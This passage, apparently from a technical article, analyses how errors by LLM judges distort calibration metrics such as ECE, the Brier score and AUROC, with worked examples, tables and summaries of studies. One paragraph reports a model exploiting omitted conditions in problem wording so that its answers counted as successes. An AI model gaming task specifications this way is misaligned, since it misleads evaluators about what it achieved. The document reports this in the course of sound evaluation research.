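Suppose a model's answers fall into four bins of equal size, with confidences of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The strict judge in the table has a = 0.02 and b = 0.20, which are close to the rates of the yes-or-no trivia judge that Feng and colleagues tested. The lenient judge has a = 0.20 and b = 0.02, so J is 0.78 for both.

| | True labels | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
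|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at confidence 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.395 | 0.215 |
| Accuracy at confidence 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.512 | 0.332 |
| Accuracy at confidence 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.590 | 0.410 |
| Accuracy at confidence 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| RMS calibration error | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

The model is overconfident in every bin, by 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25. The strict judge lowers measured accuracy in every bin, which widens each gap between confidence and accuracy. ECE therefore rises by about 0.08, the same amount that overall measured accuracy falls.

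The lenient judge raises measured overall accuracy by 0.10 but lowers ECE by only 0.05, because measured accuracy in the two lowest bins rises above the model's confidence. At confidence 0.3, the model is overconfident by 0.05, but the judge's verdicts make it look underconfident by 0.095.

For the same reason, making the judge more lenient doesn't keep lowering ECE. With b fixed at 0.02, ECE in this example reaches its minimum of 0.10 when a is 0.18. If a rises to 0.42, ECE goes back up to 0.13, most of it from apparent underconfidence in the lower bins. A very lenient judge can therefore produce an ECE close to the true one.

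If a model is underconfident, the effects are reversed. Strict grading lowers measured accuracy towards the model's confidence, and lenient grading raises it further above. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports both overconfidence and underconfidence in the same models, depending on whether confidence is stated in words or computed from output-token probabilities. Switching from the default grading rule to exact match lowered measured accuracy by 0.106 on average. In one prompt format, the token score was below accuracy in 14 of 15 settings and the stated confidence was above it in all 15. The stricter rule therefore made the token score look better calibrated and the stated confidence look worse.

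### Right overall, wrong in every bin

A judge's errors can cancel over the whole test without cancelling in any bin. The model's true overall accuracy in the example is 0.45. For a judge with a = 0.09 and b = 0.11, a/(a + b) is also 0.45, so the measured overall accuracy is exactly right. The measured bin accuracies are 0.29, 0.41, 0.49 and 0.61, compared with true values of 0.25, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.65. These errors make the model look better calibrated than it is at low confidence and worse at high confidence.

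ECE happens to be right as well. The model still looks overconfident in every bin, so ECE equals average confidence minus overall accuracy, or 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. Hanada and Futami (2026) derive the same straight-line formula for human annotators in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, and also note that true and noisy labels can give the same ECE in particular cases. The RMS calibration error does change here, from 0.170 to 0.185.

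An evaluator who finds that a judge and a group of experts accept the same share of answers therefore can't conclude that a and b are small. The agreement would also disappear on an easier or harder set of questions.

### A perfectly calibrated model

If a model is perfectly calibrated, m equals c, and measured accuracy at confidence c is a + J·c. The model looks underconfident when its confidence is below a/(a + b) and overconfident when it is above.

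With the rates from Lee, Zeng and colleagues (a = 0.3 and b = 0.1), a perfectly calibrated model's answers at confidences of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 have measured accuracies of 0.48, 0.60, 0.72 and 0.84. The model looks underconfident in the first three bins and overconfident in the last. If the bins hold equal numbers of answers, the measured ECE is 0.09, although the true ECE is zero.

A developer who saw this diagram might conclude that the confidences were too extreme and adjust them, replacing 0.3 with 0.48 and 0.9 with 0.84. The new confidences would match the judge's verdicts, but the model would be miscalibrated.

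Hanada and Futami tested this kind of adjustment on ordinary classifiers. They took four datasets with known labels, simulated annotators with constant error rates, and used three standard methods to adjust the classifiers' probabilities to fit the average of the noisy labels. ECE measured against the original labels got worse in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and method. In the worst case it rose from 0.064 to 0.153.

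They found the same problem with real human errors, whose rates may not be constant. On photographs that people had labelled as animals or vehicles, adjusting a classifier to the average human label reduced ECE measured against those labels from 0.028 to 0.005 but increased it against the reference labels.

### The Brier score, answer by answer

In the Brier score, each judge error changes the squared error of one answer. A wrong answer with confidence c should contribute c². If the judge accepts it, the evaluator records (1 − c)² instead. The change is

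(1 − c)² − c² = 1 − 2c

A correct answer given with confidence c should contribute (1 − c)² to the Brier score. If the judge rejects it, the evaluator records c² instead, a change of 2c − 1. Accepting a wrong answer changes the contribution by 1 − 2c, so the two kinds of error have equal and opposite effects at any given confidence.

| Confidence | Change from a false acceptance | Change from a false rejection |
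|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +0.80 | −0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| 0.95 | −0.90 | +0.90 |

A wrong answer at 95% confidence has a squared error of 0.9025, close to the maximum of 1. If the judge marks it correct, the recorded squared error is 0.0025. At 50% confidence, judge errors don't change the Brier score, because the squared error is 0.25 whether the answer is marked right or wrong.

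In a bin with confidence c and true accuracy m, the judge falsely accepts a(1 − m) of the answers and falsely rejects b·m. The average change in the bin is

a(1 − m)(1 − 2c) + b·m(2c − 1) = (1 − 2c) × [a(1 − m) − b·m]

The term in square brackets is the accuracy bias from earlier, so overstated accuracy lowers the Brier score where confidence is above 0.5 and raises it where confidence is below 0.5.

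In the four-bin example, the true Brier score is 0.255. The strict judge raises the measured score to 0.285, and the judge with the correct overall accuracy and ECE raises it to 0.268. The lenient judge lowers it only to 0.249, although it cuts ECE by a third. Its false acceptances reduce the average squared error by 0.036 at confidence 0.7 and by 0.046 at confidence 0.9, but they add 0.058 at confidence 0.3, which cancels most of the reduction.

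A model that is highly confident about everything has no low-confidence answers to offset the reduction. If the example contained only the two upper bins, the lenient judge would lower the Brier score from 0.290 to 0.249.

Judge errors also change which confidence gets the best score. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so on average a forecaster does best by stating the true probability of the outcome. When the recorded outcome is the judge's verdict, the best confidence is the probability that the judge will accept the answer, a + J·m. In the top bin of the example, where the true accuracy is 0.65, that probability is 0.707 under the lenient judge and 0.527 under the strict one.

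Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, describes the same problem for forecasts of events such as tornadoes and aircraft icing, where the record of what happened contains mistakes. Proper scoring rules then reward good forecasts of the record rather than of the weather. Ferro adds that if the quality of the observations varies over time, the scores can mask changes in the forecasts. Switching judges partway through a series of evaluations can have the same effect.

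### Why leniency matters most on hard benchmarks

False acceptances can only happen on wrong answers. When the true accuracy m is close to zero, the bias a(1 − m) − b·m is close to a, and b hardly matters. At a true accuracy of 5%, measured accuracy is 23.9% with the lenient judge from the example and 5.9% with the strict one.

Open mathematical problems are an extreme case. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it could probably resolve, and state a probability of success for each before trying. Across the 87 problems in the main analysis, the model's average confidence was 0.617, but it solved 9, or 10.3%. Its ECE was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, verified the solutions.

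The model claimed no solution in most of its failures, so a judge would have had nothing to accept. But suppose it had submitted a wrong proof for each of the 78 problems it didn't solve, and the evaluator had used a judge instead of Lean. The lenient judge would have accepted about 16 wrong proofs and 9 correct ones. Measured accuracy would have been 28%, ECE about 0.34 and the Brier score about 0.31. The strict judge would have rejected about two correct proofs and accepted about two wrong ones, leaving measured accuracy at 10%.

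A small version of this error occurred on a set of 92 problems. The researchers had left conditions out of the wording of two problems, and the model exploited the omissions. Its answers were correct for the problems as written but did not settle the intended conjectures. Khaitan and colleagues report results with and without these two answers counted as successes. Counting them raises the number solved from 9 to 11, lowers ECE from 0.517 to 0.495 and lowers the Brier score from 0.350 to 0.347. Accepting 2 of 83 failures is a false acceptance rate of only 2.4%, but it increases the number of apparent successes by more than a fifth.

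The measured accuracy limits how lenient a judge can have been. As long as J is positive, the measured accuracy, a + J·m, is at least a, apart from sampling error. When *Humanity's Last Exam* was launched, its judge accepted 2.7% of GPT-4o's answers, so the false acceptance rate on those answers was at most about 2.7%. Leniency could have accounted for all of GPT-4o's measured accuracy, but for no more than about 3 percentage points of its 89% calibration error.

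The limit becomes less useful as scores rise. Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on the same benchmark, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a report from DeepLearning.AI. A score that high is compatible with almost any plausible value of a. False rejections also matter much more at that score, because about half the answers are correct.

Measured accuracy sets no such limit on b, because a low score may mean that the questions are hard or that the grader rejects correct answers. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review six physics benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Sol originally scored 26.5% on 100 questions from one of them, PHYBench. It scored 90.2% after the researchers removed 13 flawed questions and replaced the grader. The original grader was a program, not a language model, and it rejected correct answers written in an equivalent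 form, such as P/(3√6) instead of (√6/18)P.

Those two scores imply that the original grader rejected at least about two thirds of the correct answers. A well-calibrated model that stated 90% confidence on every question would have looked overconfident by more than 60 percentage points.

On the physics questions of *Humanity's Last Exam*, the same model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but for a different reason. Ansari and colleagues attributed most of the errors they found there to faulty questions and references, and kept only 116 of the 202 questions. Correct answers rejected because of a wrong reference add to b even if the judge follows its prompt exactly.

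### Why more questions do not help

The bias depends on a, b and m but not on the number of questions, so a larger test reduces random variation in the measured accuracy without reducing the bias.

In the four-bin example, true accuracy is 45%, but accuracy measured by the lenient judge averages 55.1%. The table shows a typical 95% confidence interval that accounts only for sampling error.

| Number of questions | Typical 95% interval |
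|---|---|
| 100 | 45.4% to 64.8% |
| 2,500 | 53.1% to 57.1% |
| 10,000 | 54.1% to 56.1% |

The interval nearly includes the true value with 100 questions but misses it by nine points with 10,000, even though the larger sample makes the result look far more trustworthy. Similarly, adding questions removes the upward bias that ECE has in small samples, but the estimate settles at 0.10 instead of 0.15.

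*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) shows the effect in simulations of a related task, ranking models from the verdicts of several judges. A standard method treated all the judges as equally reliable when they were not. Its 95% intervals contained the true scores less than 95% of the time, and this share fell as the amount of data grew, because the intervals shrank around biased estimates.

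Extra judges whose mistakes are independent can help more than extra questions. Hanada and Futami simulated three annotators with false acceptance rates of 8%, 13% and 18% and false rejection rates of 16%, 11% and 6%. A majority vote of the three has a false acceptance rate of 4.4% and a false rejection rate of 3.2%. These lower rates still leave a bias that adding questions cannot remove. On a benchmark where the true accuracy is 10%, the accuracy measured by majority vote would be 13.7%.

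## When judge errors depend on the model's confidence

The formulas for constant error rates no longer work if a judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer given at 90% confidence than one given at 30%. Each error rate is then a function of confidence, with a(c) the false acceptance rate and b(c) the false rejection rate among answers with confidence c. A judge has confidence-dependent error if either rate changes with c.

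A judge can make mistakes more often in some bins than in others even when a and b do not depend on the model's confidence. The lenient judge in the four-bin example (a = 0.20, b = 0.02) misgrades 15.5% of the answers at confidence 0.3 but only 8.3% at confidence 0.9. It accepts 20% of the wrong answers in both bins, but misgrades more answers in the lower bin because a larger share of them are wrong.

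### Leniency at high confidence

With rates that vary, measured accuracy in a bin is

measured accuracy = a(c) + (1 − a(c) − b(c)) × m(c)

Suppose a judge grades the same four bins with b = 0.02 in every bin, but accepts 5% of the wrong answers in the lower three bins and 35% in the top one.

| Confidence | True accuracy | False acceptance rate | Measured accuracy | Corrected with pooled rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
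| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.283 | 0.209 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.422 | 0.368 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.515 | 0.473 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.760 | 0.750 |
| All | 0.45 | 0.098 | 0.495 | 0.450 |

The last column gives the accuracies an evaluator would get by estimating one false acceptance rate for the whole test, 0.098, and solving the constant-rate formula for true accuracy. This correction recovers overall accuracy exactly, but it lowers the top bin only from 0.76 to 0.75 and pushes the lower three bins, which were nearly right, below their true values.

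The correction also raises ECE from the 0.105 measured with the judge's verdicts to its true value of 0.15, because the model still looks overconfident in every bin. But the corrected figures put the largest gap at confidence 0.7, and the true largest gap is at 0.9. A user who relied on the corrected figures and acted only on answers given with 90% confidence would expect 25 errors per 100 answers and get 35.

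This judge accepts fewer than half as many wrong answers as the judge with a constant a of 0.20, yet it lowers ECE almost as much. It lowers the Brier score from 0.255 to 0.235, while the constant judge lowers it only to 0.249. More than half of this judge's false acceptances are at confidence 0.9, where each one reduces the recorded squared error by 0.8.

Constant error rates always shrink the differences between bins. Here the difference in accuracy between the top and bottom bins grows from 0.40 to 0.48, so the model's confidence looks more informative than it is. If the false acceptance rate rose more steeply with confidence, it could hide the overconfidence completely. With b still at 0.02, false acceptance rates of 7%, 18%, 42% and 75% in the four bins would put every point of the reliability diagram on the diagonal.

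If the judge is instead lenient at low confidence, accepting 35% of the wrong answers at confidence 0.3 and 5% elsewhere, the lowest bin has a measured accuracy of 0.51. The model looks underconfident by 0.21 in that bin, and ECE rises to 0.18.

Measured accuracy is still an upper limit on the false acceptance rate within each bin, as it is for the whole test. The limit is least useful in bins where measured accuracy is high. A measured accuracy of 0.76 is compatible with any value of a(c) up to 0.76.

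### Assured and hedged wording

A model's wording may vary with its confidence, and the judge usually receives that wording. The judge for *Humanity's Last Exam* also receives the stated confidence, because it has to extract the number from the response. If either affects the verdict, the judge's error rates may vary with confidence.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests this most directly, with a benchmark called EMBER. It contains 2,000 answers by GPT-4 and New Bing to short factual questions, with human labels. GPT-4o rewrote the answers to add an expression of certainty, such as "I am confident that", or of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and human annotators refined the results. Five judges then graded the neutral, assured and hedged versions against a reference answer. The table gives the error rates of four of the judges on GPT-4's answers.

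| Judge | a, neutral | a, assured | a, hedged | b, neutral | b, assured | b, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% | 7.3% | 8.8% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 8.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% | 5.2% | 5.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% | 5.0% | 9.9% | 52.2% |

Most of the judges penalized hedging, but they did not reward assurance. GPT-4o rejected 7.3% of correct answers in neutral wording and 26.3% of the same answers when they were hedged. It was slightly stricter with assured answers than with neutral ones. GPT-4-turbo, however, was slightly more lenient with hedged answers. The effect of hedging also depended on which system wrote the answers. Hedging raised GPT-4o's false rejection rate by 6.6 percentage points on New Bing's answers, compared with 19 points in the case above.

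Wording had almost no effect on human graders. Three groups of three people graded the same 100 answers, with each group seeing one version. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both neutral and assured wording and 87.0% for hedged wording.

Suppose the model in the four-bin example hedges its answers in the lower two bins and sounds assured in the upper two. With GPT-4o's error rates, measured accuracy would be 0.27, 0.36, 0.54 and 0.65, compared with 0.37, 0.48, 0.55 and 0.67 if all the answers were worded neutrally. Hedging lowers measured accuracy by about 0.10 in the lower bins, while assured wording hardly changes it in the upper ones. GPT-4o is strict with hesitant answers but not especially lenient with confident ones. Llama 3 8B comes closer to the earlier example, since it accepted 13% of the hedged wrong answers and 38% of the assured ones.

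Newer models also mark down hedged text. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 research papers in more confident and in more hedged language, and told it to keep the content the same. Six models then reviewed both versions, and all six gave the higher score to the confident version more often than to the hedged one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher on 40% of the papers and lower on 6%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the least affected, the figures were 36% and 27%.

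Macharla Vasu and colleagues also tested three of the reviewers after editing hedges and expressions of certainty separately. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered all three reviewers' scores, while removing expressions of certainty had a clear effect on only one. As in EMBER, expressing doubt lowered scores more than expressing certainty raised them. However, the reviewers rated the overall quality of long papers without a reference, so these results do not give error rates for a judge that checks short answers.

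The size of the effect depends on the judge's prompt. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports an experiment in which judges compared two answers, one reworded to sound more assertive. The rewording shifted verdicts towards that answer by 4 to 11 percentage points with an ordinary prompt, 8 to 14 points with a second prompting method and at most 2 points with a third.

Some rejections of hedged answers follow from the grading rules. EMBER's hedges include "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge might reasonably treat as a refusal. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) instructs the judge to mark "maybe X or Y" as incorrect unless both candidates are right. That rule penalizes giving two answers rather than expressing doubt about one. Chhikara, by contrast, told the judge to allow hedging.

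A judge may also be persuaded by the reasoning that comes with an answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with and without the graded model's reasoning. In one test, Qwen3-8B accepted 63.8% of answers without the reasoning and 93.6% with it. The published figures imply that the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share of correct answers it rejected fell from 24% to 1%.

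These experiments measured how wording and reasoning affect verdicts, but not whether the wording matched the graded model's confidence. A model may state 60% confidence and still write a plain, assured sentence. Its wording would then not make the judge's errors depend on confidence. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that vocabulary or writing style could affect both a model's stated confidence and the judge, but the common cause they demonstrated was answer length.

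### False beliefs that both models share

In an example from Chhikara, a model was asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and answered "Geoffrey Hinton" with 93% confidence. The correct answer is Michio Sugeno. A judge without a reference answer might make the same association between Hinton and a neural-network prize and accept the model's answer.

If a false belief is common in training data, the graded model may be confident in it and the judge may fail to notice the error. False acceptances would then be concentrated at high confidence. Researchers have measured how often models share mistakes, but the idea that shared mistakes are also the most confident ones is still mostly conjecture.

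Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, well above the third expected from random choices among the wrong options. On a second dataset, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Choosing a judge from another company therefore removes only part of the problem. Adding more judges may not remove it either, since Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges.

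*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studied free-text answers to 8,707 questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, all of which models can also answer without seeing the options. The 39 models answered each question in both formats, and nine judges graded the free-text answers without reference answers. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate how similar each judge's mistakes were to each model's, beyond the similarity expected by chance given their accuracy. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65).

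For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate, scoring 51% against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The clearest case of shared beliefs is a model that grades its own answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), judges compared their own answers with those of other models on mathematics, knowledge and programming questions that a program could mark. When its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own 86% of the time on the mathematics questions and 73% on the knowledge questions. More accurate models gave fewer wrong answers, but they were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

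These figures overstate the effect of authorship. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated experiments of this kind with a control. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and checked how often the judge chose the replacement. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. Some models still had a clear bias. On the knowledge questions, for example, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 19 percentage points more often than the replacements.

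The control does not rule out beliefs that several models share, because the replacement may contain the same mistake as the judge's answer. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only replacements with the same mistake. The other 90% could therefore come from shared beliefs, from questions that are hard to judge, or both.

Judge errors are more likely to depend on confidence when the judge also produces the confidence scores. Suppose an evaluator asks a model how likely its answer is to be correct, then has the same model judge the answer without a reference. The confidence and the verdict both reflect the model's opinion of the answer, so the judge will tend to accept the wrong answers that received the highest confidence. Santilli and colleagues warn that using one model in both roles could make the confidence method look better than it is.

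Giving the judge a correct reference answer should prevent many of these errors, because the judge no longer has to rely on its own beliefs. Reference answers had this effect in tests by Krumdick and colleagues.

### Difficult questions

A difficult question may both lower the graded model's confidence and make the judge less reliable. The judge's errors would then vary with the model's confidence even if the wording had no effect on the judge and the two shared no false beliefs.

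Krumdick and colleagues showed that judges without a reference answer do worse on questions they cannot answer themselves. Roytburg and colleagues found that when a judge had failed a question, its votes were about as uncertain on another model's wrong answer as on its own. This suggests that the uncertainty came from the question.

Difficulty alone, however, would usually put the judge's errors on low-confidence answers, because models tend to be less sure about questions they find hard. The errors that hide overconfidence in the top bin fall on high-confidence answers, and difficulty would cause those only when a question looks easy but is not, such as one that invites a common misconception. The judge and the graded model may also share a false belief about such a question, so it is hard to separate the effect of difficulty from that of shared beliefs.

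A reference answer also weakens this effect. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, when GPT-4o was given a human reference, its kappa was higher on the questions it had failed than on those it had answered correctly. Difficulty may still matter when the answer is hard to compare with the reference, as when both are long algebraic expressions.

### How to test for dependence

Few studies break down a judge's error rates by the graded model's confidence. Chhikara's check is typical, with a single kappa for 100 responses.

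Feng and colleagues provide indirect evidence that it matters which answers a judge misgrades. In one comparison, a judge's scores led to the wrong choice among several methods of producing confidence. The researchers shuffled the judge's errors at random among answers from the same dataset and model that had the same correctness label. The wrong choice recurred in only 8.2% of the shuffles, so it depended on which answers the judge had misgraded as well as how many. They examined this case because the judge's choice was wrong, so the result does not show how common the problem is.

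An evaluator can test for dependence directly:

1. Have the judge grade every answer, and save the verdicts before anyone labels the answers.
2. Divide the answers into confidence bands and draw a random sample from each, including answers that the judge rejected.
3. Ask annotators to label the sampled answers without seeing the verdicts or the confidences. They should look up the facts, because comparing the answers with the references would hide any errors in the references.
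4. Calculate the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted in each band, and the share of correct answers that it rejected.
5. Have the judge grade the same answers again after removing the stated confidence, the hedging and the reasoning.

The fourth step compares how often the judge accepts wrong answers in each band, so differences in accuracy between bands do not affect it. In the four-bin example, finding 100 wrong answers takes about 286 labels in the top bin and 162 in the other three combined. If the judge accepts 35 of the 100 in the top bin and 5 of the 100 in the others, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 20 to 40. With samples of this size, a difference between 10% and 5% would be within sampling error. On questions with a reliable mechanical check, the evaluator can identify wrong answers without human labels and use a much larger sample.

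The second grading shows how much of the difference between the bands comes from presentation. If the false acceptance rate falls from 35% to 12% in the top band and stays at 5% in the lower bands, the wording, reasoning and stated confidence account for 23 points of the original 30-point difference. Removing them one at a time would show which of the three matters.

The edits must leave the answer itself unchanged. "It was probably Shere Khan, but I'm not sure" can become "Shere Khan", but "Shere Khan or Bing Russell" has to keep both names. If a language model makes the edits, a person should check that it has not corrected any wrong answers. The evaluator should also run the judge again on the unedited answers, since some verdicts will change by chance even without edits.

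The evaluator can investigate any remaining difference by asking the judge to answer each question before it sees the graded model's answer. Shared beliefs are the likely cause if the judge mostly accepts wrong answers that match its own and such matches are more common at high confidence. If the judge often accepts wrong answers that differ from its own wrong answer, difficulty is a better explanation.

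## How judged labels change which confidence method looks best

Evaluators often compute several confidence scores for the same answers, such as one the model states and one computed from its outputs, and keep the one that performs best. Judge errors that lower every method's result equally don't affect this choice, but errors that change which method ranks best may lead the evaluator to keep a worse one without noticing.

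### Constant error rates shrink AUROC

With judged labels, AUROC compares a random accepted answer with a random rejected one, and some of those answers are in the wrong group.

Suppose a model answers 100 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge's error rates are a = 0.05 and b = 0.02. The judge accepts 98 correct answers and 45 wrong ones, and rejects 2 correct answers and 855 wrong ones. About 68.5% of the accepted answers are correct, and 99.8% of the rejected answers are wrong.

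Suppose we pick at random one answer the judge accepted and one it rejected. Assume also that the judge's errors are unrelated to confidence, both among correct answers and among wrong ones. Let A be the true AUROC.

- If the accepted answer is correct and the rejected one is wrong, the accepted answer has the higher confidence with probability A.
- If both are correct or both are wrong, the probability is 0.5.
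- If the accepted answer is wrong and the rejected one is correct, the probability is 1 − A.

Averaging over these cases gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + F × (A − 0.5)

where F = (share of accepted answers that are correct) + (share of rejected answers that are wrong) − 1

In the example, F is 0.683, so a true AUROC of 0.85 is measured as 0.74.

F also equals J × m(1 − m) / [q(1 − q)], where m is the true accuracy and q is the measured accuracy, so F depends on both the judge and the share of answers that are correct. The table uses the same judge (J = 0.93) and a true AUROC of 0.85 throughout.

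| True accuracy | Accepted answers that are correct | Rejected answers that are wrong | F | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.5% | 99.98% | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 95.1% | 97.9% | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 99.4% | 84.1% | 0.84 | 0.79 |

At 1% accuracy, most of the answers the judge accepts are wrong, and a method that separates right from wrong answers well looks barely better than chance.

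*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves the general result for classifiers trained on mislabelled data. If α is the share of apparent positives that are really negative, and β is the share of apparent negatives that are really positive, the measured AUROC is (1 − α − β) × A + (α + β)/2. This is the formula above with F = 1 − α − β.

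A simpler version appears in a paper on language models, *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, by Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025). They suppose that each label is flipped with probability p and derive a measured AUROC of A × (1 − 2p) + p. This matches the case where half the answers are correct and both error rates equal p, which makes F equal to 1 − 2p. The assumption of balanced classes is stated in the appendix but not with the formula in the main text. With p at 0.05, the formula turns an AUROC of 0.85 into 0.815, but if only 10% of the answers are correct, the measured value is 0.74.

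In their main text, Santilli and colleagues call AUROC "noisy but *unbiased*" when the errors are independent of the confidence method, although they add that scores may regress towards 0.5. In their appendix, they derive this shrinkage and describe the value measured under the same errors as biased towards 0.5. The appendix is correct about the value of AUROC, but the errors do not bias the order of the methods.

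### When the order survives

F depends only on the answers and the judge, so it is the same for every confidence method applied to the same answers. As long as J is positive, the method with the highest true AUROC also has the highest measured AUROC, apart from sampling error. However, the measured differences are smaller, so the evaluator needs more answers to tell the methods apart. At 10% accuracy, for example, two methods with true AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.80 have measured AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.70.

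The order can change when the answers differ. Suppose one model has 10% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85, and another has 50% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.78. With the judge from the table, the measured AUROCs are 0.74 and 0.76, so the second model wrongly appears to have the more informative confidence. A ranking of models by AUROC on a hard benchmark therefore partly reflects their accuracy, even if the judge treats them all identically.

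Menon and colleagues show that balanced error shrinks in the same way as AUROC, and present evidence that these are essentially the only two measures that can be optimized on mislabelled data without knowing the error rates. The Brier score doesn't have this property, as a later example shows.

### Errors that favour one method

The shrinkage formula fails if the judge's errors depend on confidence. In the earlier four-bin example, the true AUROC is 0.66. The lenient judge with constant error rates lowers the measured AUROC to 0.63. The judge that accepts 35% of the wrong answers in the top bin and 5% elsewhere raises it to 0.69, because it marks high-confidence wrong answers as correct.

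Judge errors can change the ranking of confidence methods if they depend on one method's scores more than another's. Answer length is the best-documented cause. Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and 30 of each are correct. Length carries no information about correctness, so a method that gives shorter answers higher confidence has a true AUROC of 0.50. If the judge makes no mistakes on short answers but rejects half of the correct long ones, it accepts 30 short and 15 long answers and rejects 20 short and 35 long. The length method's measured AUROC is then 0.65. For a useful method whose scores are unrelated to length, the same errors shrink a true AUROC of 0.70 to a measured 0.65.

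Both parts of this example occur in practice. Many confidence scores are the product of the probabilities of all the tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer, so longer answers tend to get lower confidence. Many graders also penalize length. ROUGE-L F1, a common one, finds the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, and lowers the score for extra words. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29. Researchers commonly count an answer as correct only if it scores above 0.3 or 0.5, so they would mark this one wrong.

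Santilli and colleagues tested the effect on a larger scale. They applied eight confidence methods to the answers of four models with about 7 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, and scored correctness with seven different functions. Some functions compared words, some compared numerical representations of the texts, and some used a language model. The ranking of the methods changed with the scoring function, even though the confidence scores stayed the same.

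The scoring functions were checked against human labels for 450 answers, with four annotators per answer. Qwen2.5-72B (prompted as a judge) and AlignScore (a smaller model trained to compare texts) agreed best with the annotators, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that ignores extra words. These three also ranked the confidence methods more consistently than the other functions did. Results from the word-based functions depended heavily on the cut-off for a correct answer, and the best cut-off differed between datasets.

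Santilli and colleagues included two baselines that used only the number of tokens or characters in the answer. These baselines were competitive under most of the functions that compared words or representations, but came last under the language-model judges, whose scores did not vary noticeably with length. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend using a language-model judge if the evaluator first checks it against human labels for the same task.

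However, their human labels could not reveal errors that come from the references, because annotators had instructions to decide whether an answer meant the same as the reference, without using their own knowledge or doing any research.

### How much the order can change

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares GPT-4o-mini with ROUGE-L (cut-off 0.3) as graders of answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three datasets. The table gives the AUROC of six methods for Mistral on NQ-Open.

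| Method | ROUGE-L | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, moved from fourth place to first. Perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, fell from third to fifth. The paper reports a 45.9% drop in perplexity's score, but this is the difference as a percentage of the lower score. As a percentage of the ROUGE-L score, the drop is 31%.

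Constant error rates can't explain these changes, because if both graders' errors had been unrelated to the methods' scores, both would have given the true order apart from sampling error. At least one grader's errors must have favoured some methods, and comparison with human labels suggests that grader was ROUGE-L. On 200 of Mistral's answers, chosen to include many on which the graders disagreed, Cohen's kappa with the human labels was 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. Eigenscore, which performed much worse under the judge's labels, also had a correlation of 0.89 with answer length for Mistral.

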